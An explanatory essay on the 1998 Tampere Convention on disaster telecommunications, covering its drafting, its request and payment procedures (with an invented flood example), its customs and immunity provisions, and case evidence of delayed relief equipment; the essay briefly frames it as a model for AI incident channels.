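# The Tampere Convention on emergency telecommunications: how it works, how it has been used, and what it suggests for AI incidents

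## Why disaster relief needed a telecommunications treaty

The *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation* (1998) is an international treaty on communications equipment for disaster preparation and relief. Government delegates adopted it in Tampere, Finland, on 18 June 1998, and it entered into force on 8 January 2005. Member states undertake to reduce, where they can, the rules that keep foreign relief teams from bringing in and using radios and satellite terminals. They can also ask one another for telecommunications help through the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official. In a 2006 background sheet, *International regulation of telecommunications in disaster relief*, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) called the convention the first global treaty with a comprehensive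 framework for this kind of cooperation.

The Tampere Convention is a possible model for other emergency channels, the agreed routes by which states or organisations warn each other of an emergency or ask for help. Such a channel might be used for AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. How well the model would apply to AI depends partly on the narrow, practical problem the drafters were trying to solve.

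### Why relief teams carry their own radios

A disaster cuts the capacity of a telephone network just when more people want to use it. Engineers never build a network to carry every call its customers could make at once. A draft handbook on disaster communications from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2000) describes a typical residential exchange, whose designers assume that about 5% of subscribers will be on the phone at any moment. An exchange with 10,000 lines may therefore carry only 500 calls, and the next caller gets a congestion tone or no dial tone. After an earthquake, far more than 5% of subscribers try to call. Zimmermann (2003), then the official in charge of the Convention at the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), wrote in *Communications for Decision-making in Disaster Management* that every major event overloads the public networks,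 including mobile phones and the internet.

Floods, earthquakes and hurricanes also topple towers, destroy exchanges and sever landlines across a whole region, as an ITU official described in *Emergency response* (2007), an International Herald Tribune advertising supplement with text by the ITU. A small country may depend on a single satellite antenna for its links abroad, and losing it makes it harder for the government to ask for help. According to the ITU handbook, Cyclone Hollanda cut off the islands of Mauritius and Rodrigues in this way in February 1994. Local emergency services often have sturdier networks of their own, but foreign teams tend to arrive with radios that don't work with those networks or with other teams' radios.

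So relief teams bring their own communications equipment. Very high frequency (VHF) radio covers a camp or a town, high frequency (HF) radio reaches beyond about a hundred kilometres, and satellite terminals connect the site to the rest of the world. ITU's *Telecommunications in the Work of the International Federation of Red Cross* reports that by 1997 the federation had about 1,000 walkie-talkies, 250 VHF stations, 350 HF stations and more than 30 satellite stations in use. John Black, who ran the federation's telecommunications service, told the ITU about two aid workers whose truck hit a land mine near a refugee camp at Goma, in what was then Zaire. A nurse travelling on the same road called the hospital on her VHF radio, and the surgeons were ready to operate when the wounded arrived.

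Some of this equipment had only recently become easy to move. In a paper for its outer space committee, the United Nations (1990) identified small transportable earth stations as the major recent development in using space technology for disasters. By the time the treaty's history begins, a relief team could carry its own link to the outside world, but it might not be legally allowed to use it.

### The rules in the way

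Governments have traditionally treated telecommunications as a state monopoly and barred the use of equipment they have not themselves registered and licensed. The ITU handbook describes how this affects a search-and-rescue team that arrives with its own radios. Customs officers may hold the radios for assessment, and the regulator may require type approval, a certificate that a given model meets national technical standards. The team also needs a licence to transmit and frequencies to transmit on. Immigration formalities can delay the operators too.

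These rules help prevent interference. Many services share the radio spectrum, and an outsider's transmitter on the wrong frequency can drown out another, such as the local ambulance dispatcher's. People in disaster relief differed in how far they accepted the rules. The ITU handbook attributed some of the restrictions to "what can only be called paranoia" about communications in the wrong hands. The United Nations (2005), in *Tampere Convention*, a press release for the treaty's entry into force, accepted that national rules were "well founded" and objected only to their effect in an emergency.

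The second complaint is more useful because it identifies timing as the problem. The United Nations pointed out that the officials who grant authorisations are usually out of reach in a disaster. Even a willing government can't grant permission if nobody is available to sign it, so governments have to settle permission beforehand. Since help might come from almost any country, one common agreement looks much easier than a separate one for every pair of countries.

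International radio agreements had given ships' distress calls priority since the early twentieth century, but relief work on land was covered mostly by recommendations. According to the IFRC sheet, the International Conference of the Red Cross asked governments in 1977 to authorise relief workers in advance to use telephone, telex and radio. In 1979 a world radio conference passed a resolution urging governments to assign the Red Cross frequencies for disaster work. Black told the ITU in 1997 that an international convention that solved the problem would mean "fewer headaches for us".

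### From Geneva to entry into force

The treaty took about fourteen years to go from idea to law, and very little happened in three of those years. In 1990, the UN organised an International Conference on Disaster Communications in Geneva as part of its decade for natural disaster reduction. The Convention's preamble cites the conference's proceedings on the power of telecommunications in disaster response as an early step towards the treaty.

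A second conference, in Tampere in 1991, adopted a declaration. *The Tampere declaration on disaster communications* (1991) called for a binding convention to limit or remove regulatory barriers, and for an intergovernmental conference to prepare the negotiations no later than 1993. But the experts behind it came from relief organisations, regulators and companies, according to ITU's *Second Tampere Conference on Disaster Communications*, and could not commit any state. The deadline passed, and the ITU's Secretary-General wrote in the *Report on Implementation of Resolution 7 of WTDC-94* (1998) that the subject "seemed to have been dormant since 1991" until the agency's development conference took it up in Buenos Aires in 1994.

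The ITU is the UN agency through which governments coordinate their use of radio frequencies, and its constitution gives it a mandate to promote safety of life through telecommunications. Its member governments unanimously adopted a resolution in Buenos Aires with the experts' Tampere Declaration attached, and endorsed it again in Kyoto the same year.

The Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications (WGET), an open forum convened by OCHA and its predecessors, drafted the treaty. UN agencies, the Red Cross, other relief organisations, companies and academics took part, so the first drafts came largely from the people whose radios were being held up. The April 1996 draft (WGET, 1996) differs in some revealing ways from the treaty that governments adopted two years later.

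| Subject | Draft of April 1996 | Text of June 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| States needed for entry into force | Six (a provisional figure) | Thirty |
| Coordination | An operational and a technical coordinator | An operational coordinator, with ITU support |
| Inventory of available equipment | Compulsory for every State Party | Details of equipment at each state's discretion |
| Immunities for foreign helpers | No exception for national law | Only "to the extent permitted by its national law" |
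| Removal of regulatory barriers | "Where possible" | "When possible, and in conformity with their national law" |
| Equipment for monitoring hazards | To "provide early warning" | To "provide information" |

ITU's *Annotated Text of Selected Articles of the Tampere Convention* (2007), an unofficial commentary that began as a background paper for a 2006 conference, records some of the reasons. The United Kingdom worried about the cost of keeping inventories. In some countries private bodies held the stocks, and no law could make them disclose what they had. The threshold of thirty was a compromise between delegations that wanted the treaty in force as early as possible and others that wanted to wait for half the members of the UN or the ITU.

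Most of these changes reduced what a government had to promise, but the higher threshold delayed the Convention's entry into force. By the commentary's count, seven states had joined by the end of 2000, so with the draft's threshold of six the Convention would have been in force about four years sooner.

Governments agreed on the text of the Tampere Convention at the Intergovernmental Conference on Emergency Telecommunications (ICET-98), which met in Tampere from 16 to 18 June 1998. Seventy-six states attended, 16 of them as observers, and 33 signed on the last day.

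For most of them, that signature was only a first step. A state that signs subject to ratification is bound only when it ratifies, which means completing whatever its own law requires, often a vote in parliament, and then depositing a formal document of consent. Acceptance and approval are other names for the same step. A state that did not sign can join later in a single step, called accession. Article 12 also allows a definitive signature, which binds the state at once. The documents go to the UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps its records and notifies other states of who has joined.

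A state that has consented by any of these routes is a State Party. A state that signed subject to ratification but did not ratify is only a signatory, and the Convention's obligations do not bind it. When a state joins, it may also attach a reservation declaring that it does not accept some part of the text. Venezuela, for example, ratified the Convention but refused to be bound by arbitration or by the International Court of Justice in disputes over it.

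States were quicker to sign the Convention than to ratify it. Sixty had signed when the signature period closed in June 2003. The Convention had four States Parties at the end of 1999 and 15 at the end of 2002. Eleven more joined in 2003, and the total reached thirty in 2004. The Convention entered into force on 8 January 2005, thirty days after the thirtieth state consented to be bound and about two weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami.

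### Disasters, assistance and helpers

Article 1 of the Convention defines a disaster as "a serious disruption of the functioning of society" that poses a significant, widespread threat to human life, health, property or the environment. The cause may be accident, nature or human activity, and the disaster may develop suddenly or through a long, complex process. An earthquake qualifies, and a drought or a chemical accident could too. A single collapsed building probably would not, because the threat has to be widespread. The treaty also applies before a disaster, since "disaster mitigation" includes predicting disasters and preparing for them. The delegates at ICET-98 chose not to set any time limits.

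The definition of telecommunication assistance is equally broad. It means providing telecommunication resources, or any other support intended to make those resources easier to use. The resources include equipment, operators, information, training, radio spectrum and network capacity. Handsets and satellite capacity both count, and a generator to power a radio mast presumably does too.

A non-State entity is any body other than a state that is concerned with disaster relief or with providing telecommunications for it. The definition explicitly includes the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement and non-governmental organisations. Under Article 1, non-governmental organisations include "private and corporate entities", so the term covers satellite operators and equipment makers as well as charities. Non-State entities can give help under the Convention but cannot request it.

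Relief workers need radios in wars at least as badly as in floods, and Black's example of why radios matter involved a land mine, but the convention's definition of a disaster does not mention war. According to the ITU commentary, the drafters chose "disasters" over the wider term "humanitarian crisis" for political reasons, because they feared that a treaty covering potentially armed conflict might not be adopted at all. Some early drafts covered only "natural disasters". The adopted definition does not expressly exclude war, and "human activity" could be read to include it, but a government in a civil war still has room to argue that the treaty does not apply.

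### An assistance treaty, not an alarm

The Convention mainly arranges help; it does not set up a hotline between governments or an alarm system. In ITU's account of the Tampere conferences, Professor F. Cate, who advised the chairman of ICET-98, listed its contributions, and warning was not among them: a structure for handling requests and reducing obstacles before disasters occur, a way to develop and share model agreements, and "the force of multinational moral persuasion".

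The convention covers warning only weakly, in Article 3, where the States Parties agree to cooperate in using telecommunications for disaster mitigation and relief. Under the article, such use "may include" equipment to predict and monitor hazards and provide information about them. It may also include sharing information about natural hazards, health hazards (including epidemics) and disasters, both between states and with the people at risk. But the article doesn't specify what would trigger a warning, who must send it or how quickly. Article 4 is firmer about requests for help, which the Emergency Relief Coordinator must pass on immediately. Keeping the 1996 draft's reference to "early warning" would not have changed much, since it too was only an example of what states might do.

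OCHA runs a duty system day and night to watch for disasters and alert the international community when a country is likely to need help. The ITU handbook describes this as part of OCHA's ordinary work, separate from its functions under the Convention, and none of the tasks the treaty gives the Emergency Relief Coordinator requires such a system.

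## How a request for help moves through the treaty

Only a government can start the process. Under Article 4, a State Party that needs telecommunication assistance may ask any other State Party directly or through the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the treaty's operational coordinator. The requesting government makes the first judgement about whether the event qualifies as a disaster, because nobody has to certify it. Trillard (2007), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that the Convention's broad definition of a disaster could cover a large terrorist attack.

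### Asking and answering

The requesting government has to state the scope and type of help it needs and list the measures it has taken under Articles 5 and 9, which deal with legal protection for foreign helpers and with regulatory barriers. A donor deciding whether to send expensive equipment will want to know if customs officers will let it in. The government also has to supply any other information a donor might need, but only "when practicable", which is sensible because its officials may not have working phones.

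Article 4 doesn't require the request to be in writing, so a minister could make it by telephone as long as the call covers the required information. If the request is sent to the coordinator, the coordinator must immediately pass it to "all other appropriate States Parties". The Convention doesn't define "appropriate", so the coordinator has some discretion over which states to contact. If the government asks another state directly, it must tell the coordinator as soon as possible.

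Each State Party that receives a request must "promptly" decide whether it will help and tell the requesting state. If it will, it also states what it can provide, on what terms and at what cost. The Convention sets no deadline in hours or days. Where the English text has "promptly", the French text, *Convention de Tampere sur la mise à disposition de ressources de télécommunication* (1998), has "immédiatement", and Article 17 makes the two versions equally authentic. In the English version of Article 4, only the coordinator has to act "immediately". A state that spent four days consulting its army and its satellite operator could probably defend that as prompt under the English text, but would have a harder time under the French.

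At this stage, a State Party asked for help is only required to answer. It does not have to help, keep equipment in reserve or give reasons for refusing, so a prompt "no" fully complies with Article 4. Never replying breaches the article, but the requesting government gains little by pointing this out during a disaster.

A state that decides to help must inform the coordinator as soon as possible, but a state that refuses only has to tell the government that asked. The coordinator therefore can't distinguish a refusal from a slow reply unless someone reports the refusal.

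### Consent, and helpers who cannot ask

The Convention allows no assistance without the requesting state's consent. That state may reject all or part of an offer, and it keeps the right to direct and supervise any help it accepts on its territory. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, a report to the French National Assembly, Glavany (2007) described the rule as an attempt to balance state sovereignty against the flexibility needed in emergencies, and called that balance "always delicate".

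The treaty strongly favours state sovereignty. If a government doesn't want to ask for help, or if the disaster has scattered the officials who could ask, other states cannot start the Article 4 process on its behalf. They can still offer help, and under Article 8 each State Party names an authority that may do so, but Article 4 contains no procedure for unrequested offers.

A government may ask non-State entities for help directly, and they may respond, subject to the laws that apply to them, but Article 4(7) bars them from making requests of their own. If a foreign charity's radios fail while it is working in a flooded district, it has to persuade the host government to request replacements. If the government does not ask, the charity must find them outside the Convention. The bar also covers intergovernmental organisations, so a UN agency would have the same problem.

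The English text bars a non-State entity from being a requesting State Party. The French is clumsily worded and, read literally, means that such an entity *might* not be one. The slip probably makes no difference, because Article 1 defines a requesting State Party as a State Party in both languages.

### Paying for help and ending it

Article 7 allows a donor to make its help conditional on payment, but the states involved must put the terms in writing before the help begins. The terms must include the requirement to pay, the amount or the method of calculating it, and details such as the currency. To save time, the donor can refer to a published price list. The requesting state owes nothing under the Convention unless it has first agreed to the terms, so a donor that sends terminals before reaching an agreement can't use Article 7 to collect payment. If both sides have agreed, the requesting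 state must pay promptly once it receives the claim, and it may not stop the money from leaving the country.

Donors must consider eight factors when deciding whether to charge and how much, including UN humanitarian principles, the impact of the disaster, the affected state's capacity to respond and the needs of developing countries. Article 7 requires only that donors take these factors into account. It sets no maximum price and exempts no poor country from charges. Copies of the treaty differ on where the article's opening paragraph sends donors for the factors. In the Dutch government's treaty series, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Verdrag van Tampere inzake de levering van telecommunicatievoorzieningen voor rampenmitigatie en noodhulpoperaties* (1998), it refers to paragraph 9, which is about charities and other outside providers. In another copy, *Tampere Convention on the Provision of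 Telecommunication Resources*, it refers to paragraph 8, which makes better sense because that paragraph lists the eight factors.

Under Article 7, the assisting state proposes the terms of payment and the requesting state pays. Some of the people who explained the article to parliaments reversed these roles. Trillard's report says the requesting state fixes, before help arrives, the sums that others will have to repay to it. Luxembourg's government gave its parliament much the same account in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention de Tampere* (2011).

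The payment rules can also cover a charity or an intergovernmental organisation, but only if the requesting state has consented to its help and the organisation has notified that state that it adheres to Articles 4, 5 and 7. Any separate agreement between the two must also be consistent with those rules.

Negotiating any of this could delay the equipment, so Article 7 makes the coordinator responsible for developing a model payment agreement that states can adapt. ITU's *The Tampere Convention*, a training page, predicts that model agreements will let states apply the treaty immediately in a sudden disaster. That is true only if the models exist and states have looked at them beforehand.

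Either side may end the assistance at any time by written notice under Article 6, without giving a reason. The two states must then consult on how to wind it up, bearing in mind the risk to human life, and the side that wants to stop must notify the coordinator. The Convention's terms continue to apply afterwards, so a state that ends the assistance must still pay what it owes for it. There is no minimum notice period, so a hospital that depends on borrowed terminals could lose them with less than a day's warning. The ITU commentary on the treaty attributes this to delegates who pointed out that no international standard existed for how long an emergency lasts. Their point is reasonable, since one flood may drain in a week and another may take two months.

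### An invented flood

The following case and its countries are invented. A flood in Avaria, a State Party, has knocked out most of the mobile network. The government wants 40 satellite terminals and a team of 12 operators for eight weeks. Belmark and Corland are also States Parties, and a foreign charity has some terminals in a warehouse.

| | Message | From | To | Timing in the text | Room for delay or refusal |
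|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for 40 terminals and 12 operators, with a list of the licence waivers and legal protections in place | Avaria | Coordinator | None | Avaria can wait as long as it likes, or never ask |
| 2 | The same request, passed on | Coordinator | Belmark, Corland and other "appropriate" States Parties | "Immediately" | No room for delay, but some choice of recipients |
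| 3 | Refusal | Corland | Avaria | "Promptly" | Corland can refuse without giving reasons |
| 4 | Offer of 25 terminals and eight named operators, with airtime charged at published rates | Belmark | Avaria | "Promptly" | Belmark can offer less than Avaria wants, and can set conditions |
| 5 | Notice that it will help | Belmark | Coordinator | "As soon as possible" | Some delay, since there is no fixed deadline |
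| 6 | Written acceptance of the terminals, the charges and six of the operators; Avaria turns down two who are serving soldiers | Avaria | Belmark | Payment terms in writing before the help begins | Avaria can reject all or part, and has no deadline for deciding |
| 7 | Request for the other 15 terminals | Avaria | Charity | None | Avaria can put off asking |
| 8 | Agreement to lend 15 terminals free, with the names of two technicians | Charity | Avaria | None | The charity can refuse, or not reply |
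| 9 | Acceptance of the loan and the technicians | Avaria | Charity | None | Avaria can refuse either |
| 10 | Written notice, in week five, that its operators are leaving | Belmark | Avaria and the coordinator | "At any time" | Avaria can't veto this, but Belmark must consult it |
| 11 | Claim for airtime | Belmark | Avaria | Payment "promptly" after the claim | Avaria can contest the bill |

In this example, Avaria gets its 40 terminals. The first six messages could pass in a day if officials on every side were willing, but they could also take two weeks without anyone clearly breaking a rule. If Belmark and the charity had also refused, Avaria would have received nothing despite following every step correctly.

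The coordinator's information is also incomplete. Article 4 requires a government to tell the coordinator when it asks another state directly for help, but not when it asks a charity. Unless someone tells the coordinator about messages 7 to 9, the coordinator knows only that 25 of the 40 terminals Avaria requested are on their way, and may keep looking for the other 15, which Avaria no longer needs.

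### If the two sides fall out

Suppose Avaria never pays for the airtime. Article 11 sets out what Belmark can do:

1. Belmark sends Avaria a written declaration that a dispute exists, with a copy to the UN Secretary-General as depositary. The two states must begin consultations promptly.
2. If they haven't settled after six months, they may ask an outsider for its good offices, meaning help in reaching a settlement without any power to impose one. The outsider can be another state, an intergovernmental organisation or even a charity.
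3. If good offices fail to produce a settlement within another six months, or if neither state seeks them, either one may request binding arbitration or take the case to the International Court of Justice. The Court is available only if both have accepted its jurisdiction over such disputes. If the case goes to both, the Court has priority.

A dispute that goes through good offices therefore takes at least a year to reach a judge or arbitrator. The procedure suits disputes over unpaid bills, missing equipment and arrested operators. It can't speed up a reply to a request for help. Avaria would also have no case against Corland for refusing, because Corland had no duty to help.

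If Avaria had been in a dispute with the charity, the charity could have relied on the State Party where it has its headquarters to take up the claim as its own. This doesn't help an organisation based in a state outside the treaty. The United States and Germany, for example, signed without ratifying, according to the list of parties in Overheid.nl's *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources*.

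Article 11 also allows a state to opt out of arbitration, the Court or both when it signs or joins. Three states have opted out of both. Venezuela did so when it signed in April 2003 and again when it ratified in May 2005, extending its reservation to cover the rule on the Court's priority. Colombia opted out when it acceded in June 2008, and Saudi Arabia when it acceded in June 2025. Overheid.nl lists no objections to these reservations. As depositary, the UN lists 50 parties on its status page, *Convention de Tampere sur la mise à disposition de ressources de télécommunication*, so arbitration remains available among the other 47.

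Under its opt-out, Venezuela can't take another state to arbitration under the Convention or be taken to arbitration itself. The reservations change very little about the Court's jurisdiction, which already depended on both sides' acceptance. They don't affect consultations, good offices or requests for help. According to the ITU commentary, no state had entered a reservation to the substantive articles as of 2007. Articles 4, 6 and 7, at least, require so little of governments that there isn't much to object to.

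### Why not just telephone?

Avaria's minister might reasonably wonder whether the treaty procedure is better than calling someone who owns satellite terminals. In 2007, a government could get free help with one call to either the ITU or Télécoms Sans Frontières, a French charity that specialises in emergency communications. By Glavany's account, the ITU supplied satellite phones and terminals after disasters and paid all the costs, including transport and use. Télécoms Sans Frontières set up satellite links within 24 hours.

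Glavany recommended that France join the Convention, though he told his committee that it no longer had the same value because the main difficulties it addressed had largely been resolved in the decade since its adoption. His evidence for this came from the managers of Télécoms Sans Frontières, which the UN had named as a first responder. Customs officers may well let a team like that through quickly but still delay one they have never heard of.

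A telephone call from Avaria to Belmark can itself be a request under Article 4 of the treaty. The formal route adds a few points to cover in the call, a message to the coordinator, and written terms if there is a charge.

The best reason for this extra trouble is legal status. People who bring help under the Convention can claim immunities and quick licensing, within the limits of the host country's law, while informal helpers depend on goodwill or some other agreement. The coordinator's contacts also help, particularly when a small government doesn't know who has 40 terminals to spare. Written terms protect both sides from a later dispute about money. The French government's impact study, annexed to Trillard's report, praised the payment rules for their clarity and transparency.

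According to the same study, the main gain in speed was likely to come later, from standing agreements that would settle the usual difficulties before a disaster. This seems right, so a government that first consults the Convention on the day of a flood will get much less out of it.

Frequent donors have more to gain than most countries. Luxembourg's government wanted to join mainly because of emergency.lu, a satellite communications system it was building with private companies to send to disasters around the world. France's study also mentioned a commercial benefit, that relief operations could give French suppliers a chance to show their products.

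The informal call is quicker and has few drawbacks if Avaria needs only a handful of phones from an agency it already knows. When the request involves 40 terminals, foreign operators and a bill, the formal route is probably worth the extra messages, provided that Avaria's customs and licensing officials are ready to let the equipment in.

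## Customs, licences and legal protection for relief teams

Avaria and Belmark, the two invented countries, could agree on 25 satellite terminals in a day, but the terminals could then spend three weeks in an airport warehouse. Article 9 of the Convention addresses the regulatory barriers that would cause this delay, and Article 5 covers the legal position of the people accompanying the terminals. *Disaster Management and the Tampere Convention* (Zhao, 2007) describes Article 9 as the core of the treaty because reducing regulatory barriers had been the treaty's main aim since 1990.

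### The barriers in Article 9

In the text published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, Article 9 lists five kinds of regulatory barrier. The first four are restrictions: on importing or exporting equipment, on using equipment or radio spectrum, on the movement of the people who operate it, and on carrying any of it through one country to reach another. The fifth is delay in applying those rules. It makes sense to include delay, because a country with a generous licensing law may still take six weeks to answer an application.

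The article then suggests six ways of reducing the barriers. A government can:

- revise the regulations;
- exempt particular equipment while relief teams are using it;
- clear equipment in advance, before any disaster;
- recognise type approvals or operating licences from other countries;
- review relief equipment faster than ordinary imports;
- waive the rules temporarily.

States may choose among these or find other methods. The WGET draft of April 1996 had only five, and the negotiators later added the recognition of foreign approvals. Recognition may be the most useful of the six for a team with standard equipment, because Avaria's engineers would not have to test a terminal that Belmark's had already passed. Like advance clearance, it has to be prepared beforehand, whereas Avaria can issue a waiver on the day of the flood if it can find the official with the power to sign it.

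Other countries have duties as well. If Belmark's terminals have to cross Corland by road, Belmark can ask Corland to let them through, and Corland must help "to the extent permitted by its national law", even though it refused to send anything itself.

Each State Party must notify the coordinator and the other parties of the measures it has taken, the procedures it offers for exemptions or quick clearance, and any conditions attached. The coordinator publishes the resulting list. But a government that has taken no measures has nothing to report, so if a government reports nothing, a donor can't tell whether it has kept every barrier or has removed some and forgotten to report it.

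### The protections in Article 5

Diplomats and UN staff have legal immunities under older treaties, and the Red Cross has agreements with the governments of most countries where it works. Staff of other charities generally have no immunities under international law, and neither do most foreign civil defence teams unless their government has made a separate agreement with the host. The IFRC's *Law and legal issues in international disaster response* (2007) described the Convention as a historic exception because it makes such protection possible for charity workers who provide telecommunications help.

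The protection covers foreign people and organisations that the host government has accepted by name. Avaria accepted six of Belmark's eight operators, so only those six could benefit. The host owes no immunities to its own citizens or permanent residents, so a local technician working beside them would have none.

Article 5 gives accepted helpers immunity from arrest, detention and legal process, but only for acts "specifically and directly related" to telecommunication assistance. An operator should be safe from prosecution for putting up an antenna without a building permit, but probably not for knocking down a pedestrian on the way to dinner. The 1996 draft was broader and covered anything helpers did in performing their duties.

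Helpers also pay no taxes or duties on their relief work or on the equipment they bring in or buy locally for it, except charges normally included in a price. The host may not seize or requisition the equipment, and creditors may not have a court seize it for debts. The host must license the equipment quickly or exempt it from licensing.

In return, helpers must respect local law and stay out of domestic affairs. Zhao compared them to guests.

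### What the qualifiers leave

Most of the treaty's duties that would get equipment across a border include an exception for national law, so the treaty is weaker than it first appears.

| Duty | Qualifier in the text | What a government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce or remove regulatory barriers (Article 9) | "When possible, and in conformity with their national law" | Keep any barrier that its legislation requires |
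| Help people and equipment cross its territory (Article 9) | "To the extent permitted by its national law" | Stop them if its law forbids entry |
| Report its measures (Article 9) | None | Take no measures, and report none |
| Grant immunities, tax exemption and protection from seizure (Article 5) | "To the extent permitted by its national law" | Refuse whatever its law does not allow |
| License equipment quickly or exempt it (Article 5) | "To the extent of its capabilities"; "in accordance with its domestic laws and regulations" | Apply its usual law as fast as its office can manage |
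| Protect helpers and their equipment (Article 5) | None | Decide how, since the text does not define protection |
| Return equipment promptly (Article 5) | None | Very little |
| Use the equipment only for disaster work (Article 5) | None | Very little |

The final safeguard in Article 9 is that nothing in the article permits anyone to violate national or international law, including customs and export controls. The 1996 draft had no equivalent, and its duty to help with transit had no exception for national law either.

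Under the general law of treaties, a state can't normally use its own legislation to justify breaching a treaty, but the Tampere Convention makes the duty to ease licensing rules subject to national law. States still have some obligation where their law leaves room to act. Suppose Avaria's telecommunications act lets a minister waive licences in an emergency. A waiver would then be both possible and lawful, so a minister's refusal to consider one, or any other way of easing the rules, would be hard to defend under Article 9. If the act instead requires a licence for every transmitter and allows no exceptions, Avaria can enforce it without breaching the Convention, and has no clear duty to ask its parliament to change the law. The Convention therefore requires most from governments whose laws are already flexible.

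The unqualified duties are useful, particularly to a donor worried about getting its terminals back. But the drafters had set out to solve the problem of getting equipment into the host country, and most of these duties begin only after the host has let it in.

The South Asian Telecommunications Regulators' Council (SATRC) read Article 5 in much the same way when it urged its members to join the Convention. SATRC (2012) advised them that they could refuse foreign helpers all immunity, as long as they stated this explicitly. That is correct for a country whose law permits no immunity, but it overstates the right of a country whose law lets a minister grant it.

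Many descriptions of the Convention leave out its qualifiers. In an online logistics guide, the United Nations tells relief workers that a country which has ratified the treaty, declared an emergency and accepted UN help "cannot impede" the use of telecommunications equipment for humanitarian work. This is wrong, because such a country can lawfully impede it whenever its own legislation requires. The Convention's obligations also don't depend on a declared emergency or UN assistance. The UN does warn in the same guide that parties may still find reasons to impede or deny access, and it sensibly advises agencies to consult local authorities and customs brokers before they import anything.

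ITU's *How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025) contains a similar error, that regulatory barriers "are waived". SATRC had copied the same sentence from the ITU in 2012. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Environment of Telecommunications on Connectivity*, Zimmermann promised donor states "un-hindered, immediate deployment" of their equipment, although he was the UN official in charge of the treaty and must have known its text well. More accurately, parties have agreed to ease their rules as far as their own law and circumstances allow.

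### Would governments have accepted more?

The obvious defence of the qualifiers is that states would not have joined without them, and Zhao's account of the politics supports this. Governments regard telecommunications as important to their economies and security, and many see regulation as a sovereign right. World Trade Organization members took about eight years to agree on opening their telecommunications markets, even though they had money to gain from it.

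Rahrig (2010), in *Love Thy Neighbor*, went further and counted the looseness as a merit. In her view, the Convention offers a framework that each country can adapt to its own telecommunications infrastructure, without demanding compliance or one rigid course of action. She has a point, since a country with two licensing officers could hardly follow the same procedure as one with a large regulator. But the qualifiers also let countries decide whether to clear a radio at all, not just how to clear it.

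The defence is hard to test. Membership grew slowly, so the qualifiers were not enough to bring states in quickly, but a stricter text might have done worse. Annex B.9 of the Istanbul Convention of 1990, a customs treaty, offers a rough comparison. It lets relief equipment in free of duty if a foreign owner lends it without charge, intends to take it back and sends it to recipients the host has approved. By the IFRC count, the annex had 37 parties in 2007, the same number as the Tampere Convention. So a fairly definite promise about customs duties was no less popular than Tampere's heavily qualified promises, which also cover radio licences and immunity from arrest. The comparison is imperfect, because governments may find licences and immunity harder to grant.

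The 1996 draft had another way to accommodate reluctant governments. Its article on immunities made no exception for national law, but it let a state enter a reservation to the main paragraphs. A government that couldn't grant immunity would have had to declare this publicly on joining, and charities could have read the declaration before they sent anyone. Under the 1998 text, the same government can join without declaring this. The negotiators could have kept the draft's approach to immunities without losing many members, since any state unwilling to grant immunity could still have opted out.

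### Why the treaty contains no frequencies

The Convention lists restrictions on spectrum among the barriers to reduce, but it reserves no frequencies for relief work and sets no technical standards.

According to the ITU commentary, those involved agreed throughout the drafting to leave out specific spectrum rules, for two reasons. Such rules would have conflicted with existing international instruments, above all the Radio Regulations, the binding ITU rules on how countries share the radio spectrum. Most states would also have found a treaty with such rules very difficult to accept, because national authorities control frequency assignments in the bands that relief teams commonly use. This is direct evidence that the drafters gave up content to win members, though it concerns spectrum and not the exceptions for national law.

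The Radio Regulations don't fill the gap. As Zimmermann explained, they set emergency frequencies for ships and aircraft but leave land services to each country, because early regulators didn't expect land-based radios to cross borders. WGET proposed common frequencies for relief agencies in 1997 and revised the proposal in 1999, but could not get it through the ITU. In 2003, the ITU's radio conference only encouraged governments to consider certain regional bands when planning for public safety and disaster relief. A 2015 ITU resolution recognised that relief teams need spectrum immediately in the first stages of a response, and also that some governments have different needs.

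Relief agencies therefore have to ask for frequencies country by country, and they have sometimes made this harder by applying separately for radio licences. Zimmermann described operations in which regulators disliked the duplicate applications, charged the agencies different fees and gave them different channels. As a result, some staff couldn't contact the radio room that was open day and night for their safety.

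Under WGET's approach, one telecommunications coordination officer dealt with the regulator on behalf of every agency. In Syria in 2003, during the Iraq crisis, this led to what Zimmermann called a very favourable framework agreement with the government. The Convention was not yet in force, so the agencies had no treaty right to invoke and got these terms by negotiating together.

### Equipment that arrived late or not at all

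The IFRC study is the best evidence of how common these problems were. In its 2006 survey, 44% of respondents reported trouble importing telecommunications equipment for disaster work, and 40% reported barriers to using it after it arrived. Among the headquarters of international humanitarian organisations, the figures were 70% and 83%. (Another passage gives the figures for difficulties with use as 37% overall and 82% for headquarters.) These are shares of respondents who had ever had a problem, not of shipments. A headquarters that runs dozens of operations has many more chances to run into one, which may explain much of why the headquarters figures are higher.

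Several of the individual cases involved trouble with very small aperture terminals (VSATs), dish antennas that connect a relief site to a satellite.

| Place and date | What happened | Was the Convention in force there? |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2001 | The authorities ordered relief agencies to dismantle a temporary mobile network before the national networks were working again | No; it was not in force anywhere |
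| Mozambique, 2002 | Customs held Red Cross radios for months, though the federation had imported them ahead of expected floods | No; it was not in force anywhere |
| Sri Lanka, after the December 2004 tsunami | The government admitted some equipment duty-free but required special permission for VSATs; one UN agency could not clear its radios | Yes, from 8 January 2005 |
| Pakistan, after the 2005 earthquake | Customs delayed VSATs significantly, though mobile networks largely made up for them | No; it took effect there on 1 March 2009 |
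| Nepal, reported in 2007 | Satellite phones had no exemption from tax, licensing or import rules | No; Nepal was a signatory only |

The Afghan case comes from Zimmermann, and the others come from the IFRC. The agencies in Afghanistan were partly responsible for their difficulty because they had built the network for UN staff but also gave phones to Afghan institutions. This made it look like a public telephone service and weakened the case for special treatment. Earlier talks with the licensing authority might have let the country keep the equipment as part of its permanent network.

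In most of these cases the treaty did not bind the government concerned, so they are evidence of the problem but not of the treaty's failure. The exception is Sri Lanka, which had ratified in October 1999 and had more than five years to prepare. The IFRC later looked for signs that the government or the relief agencies had taken the Convention into account, and found none. The UN agency with the stranded radios already had its own agreement with the government, so the Convention might not have persuaded the customs officers either.

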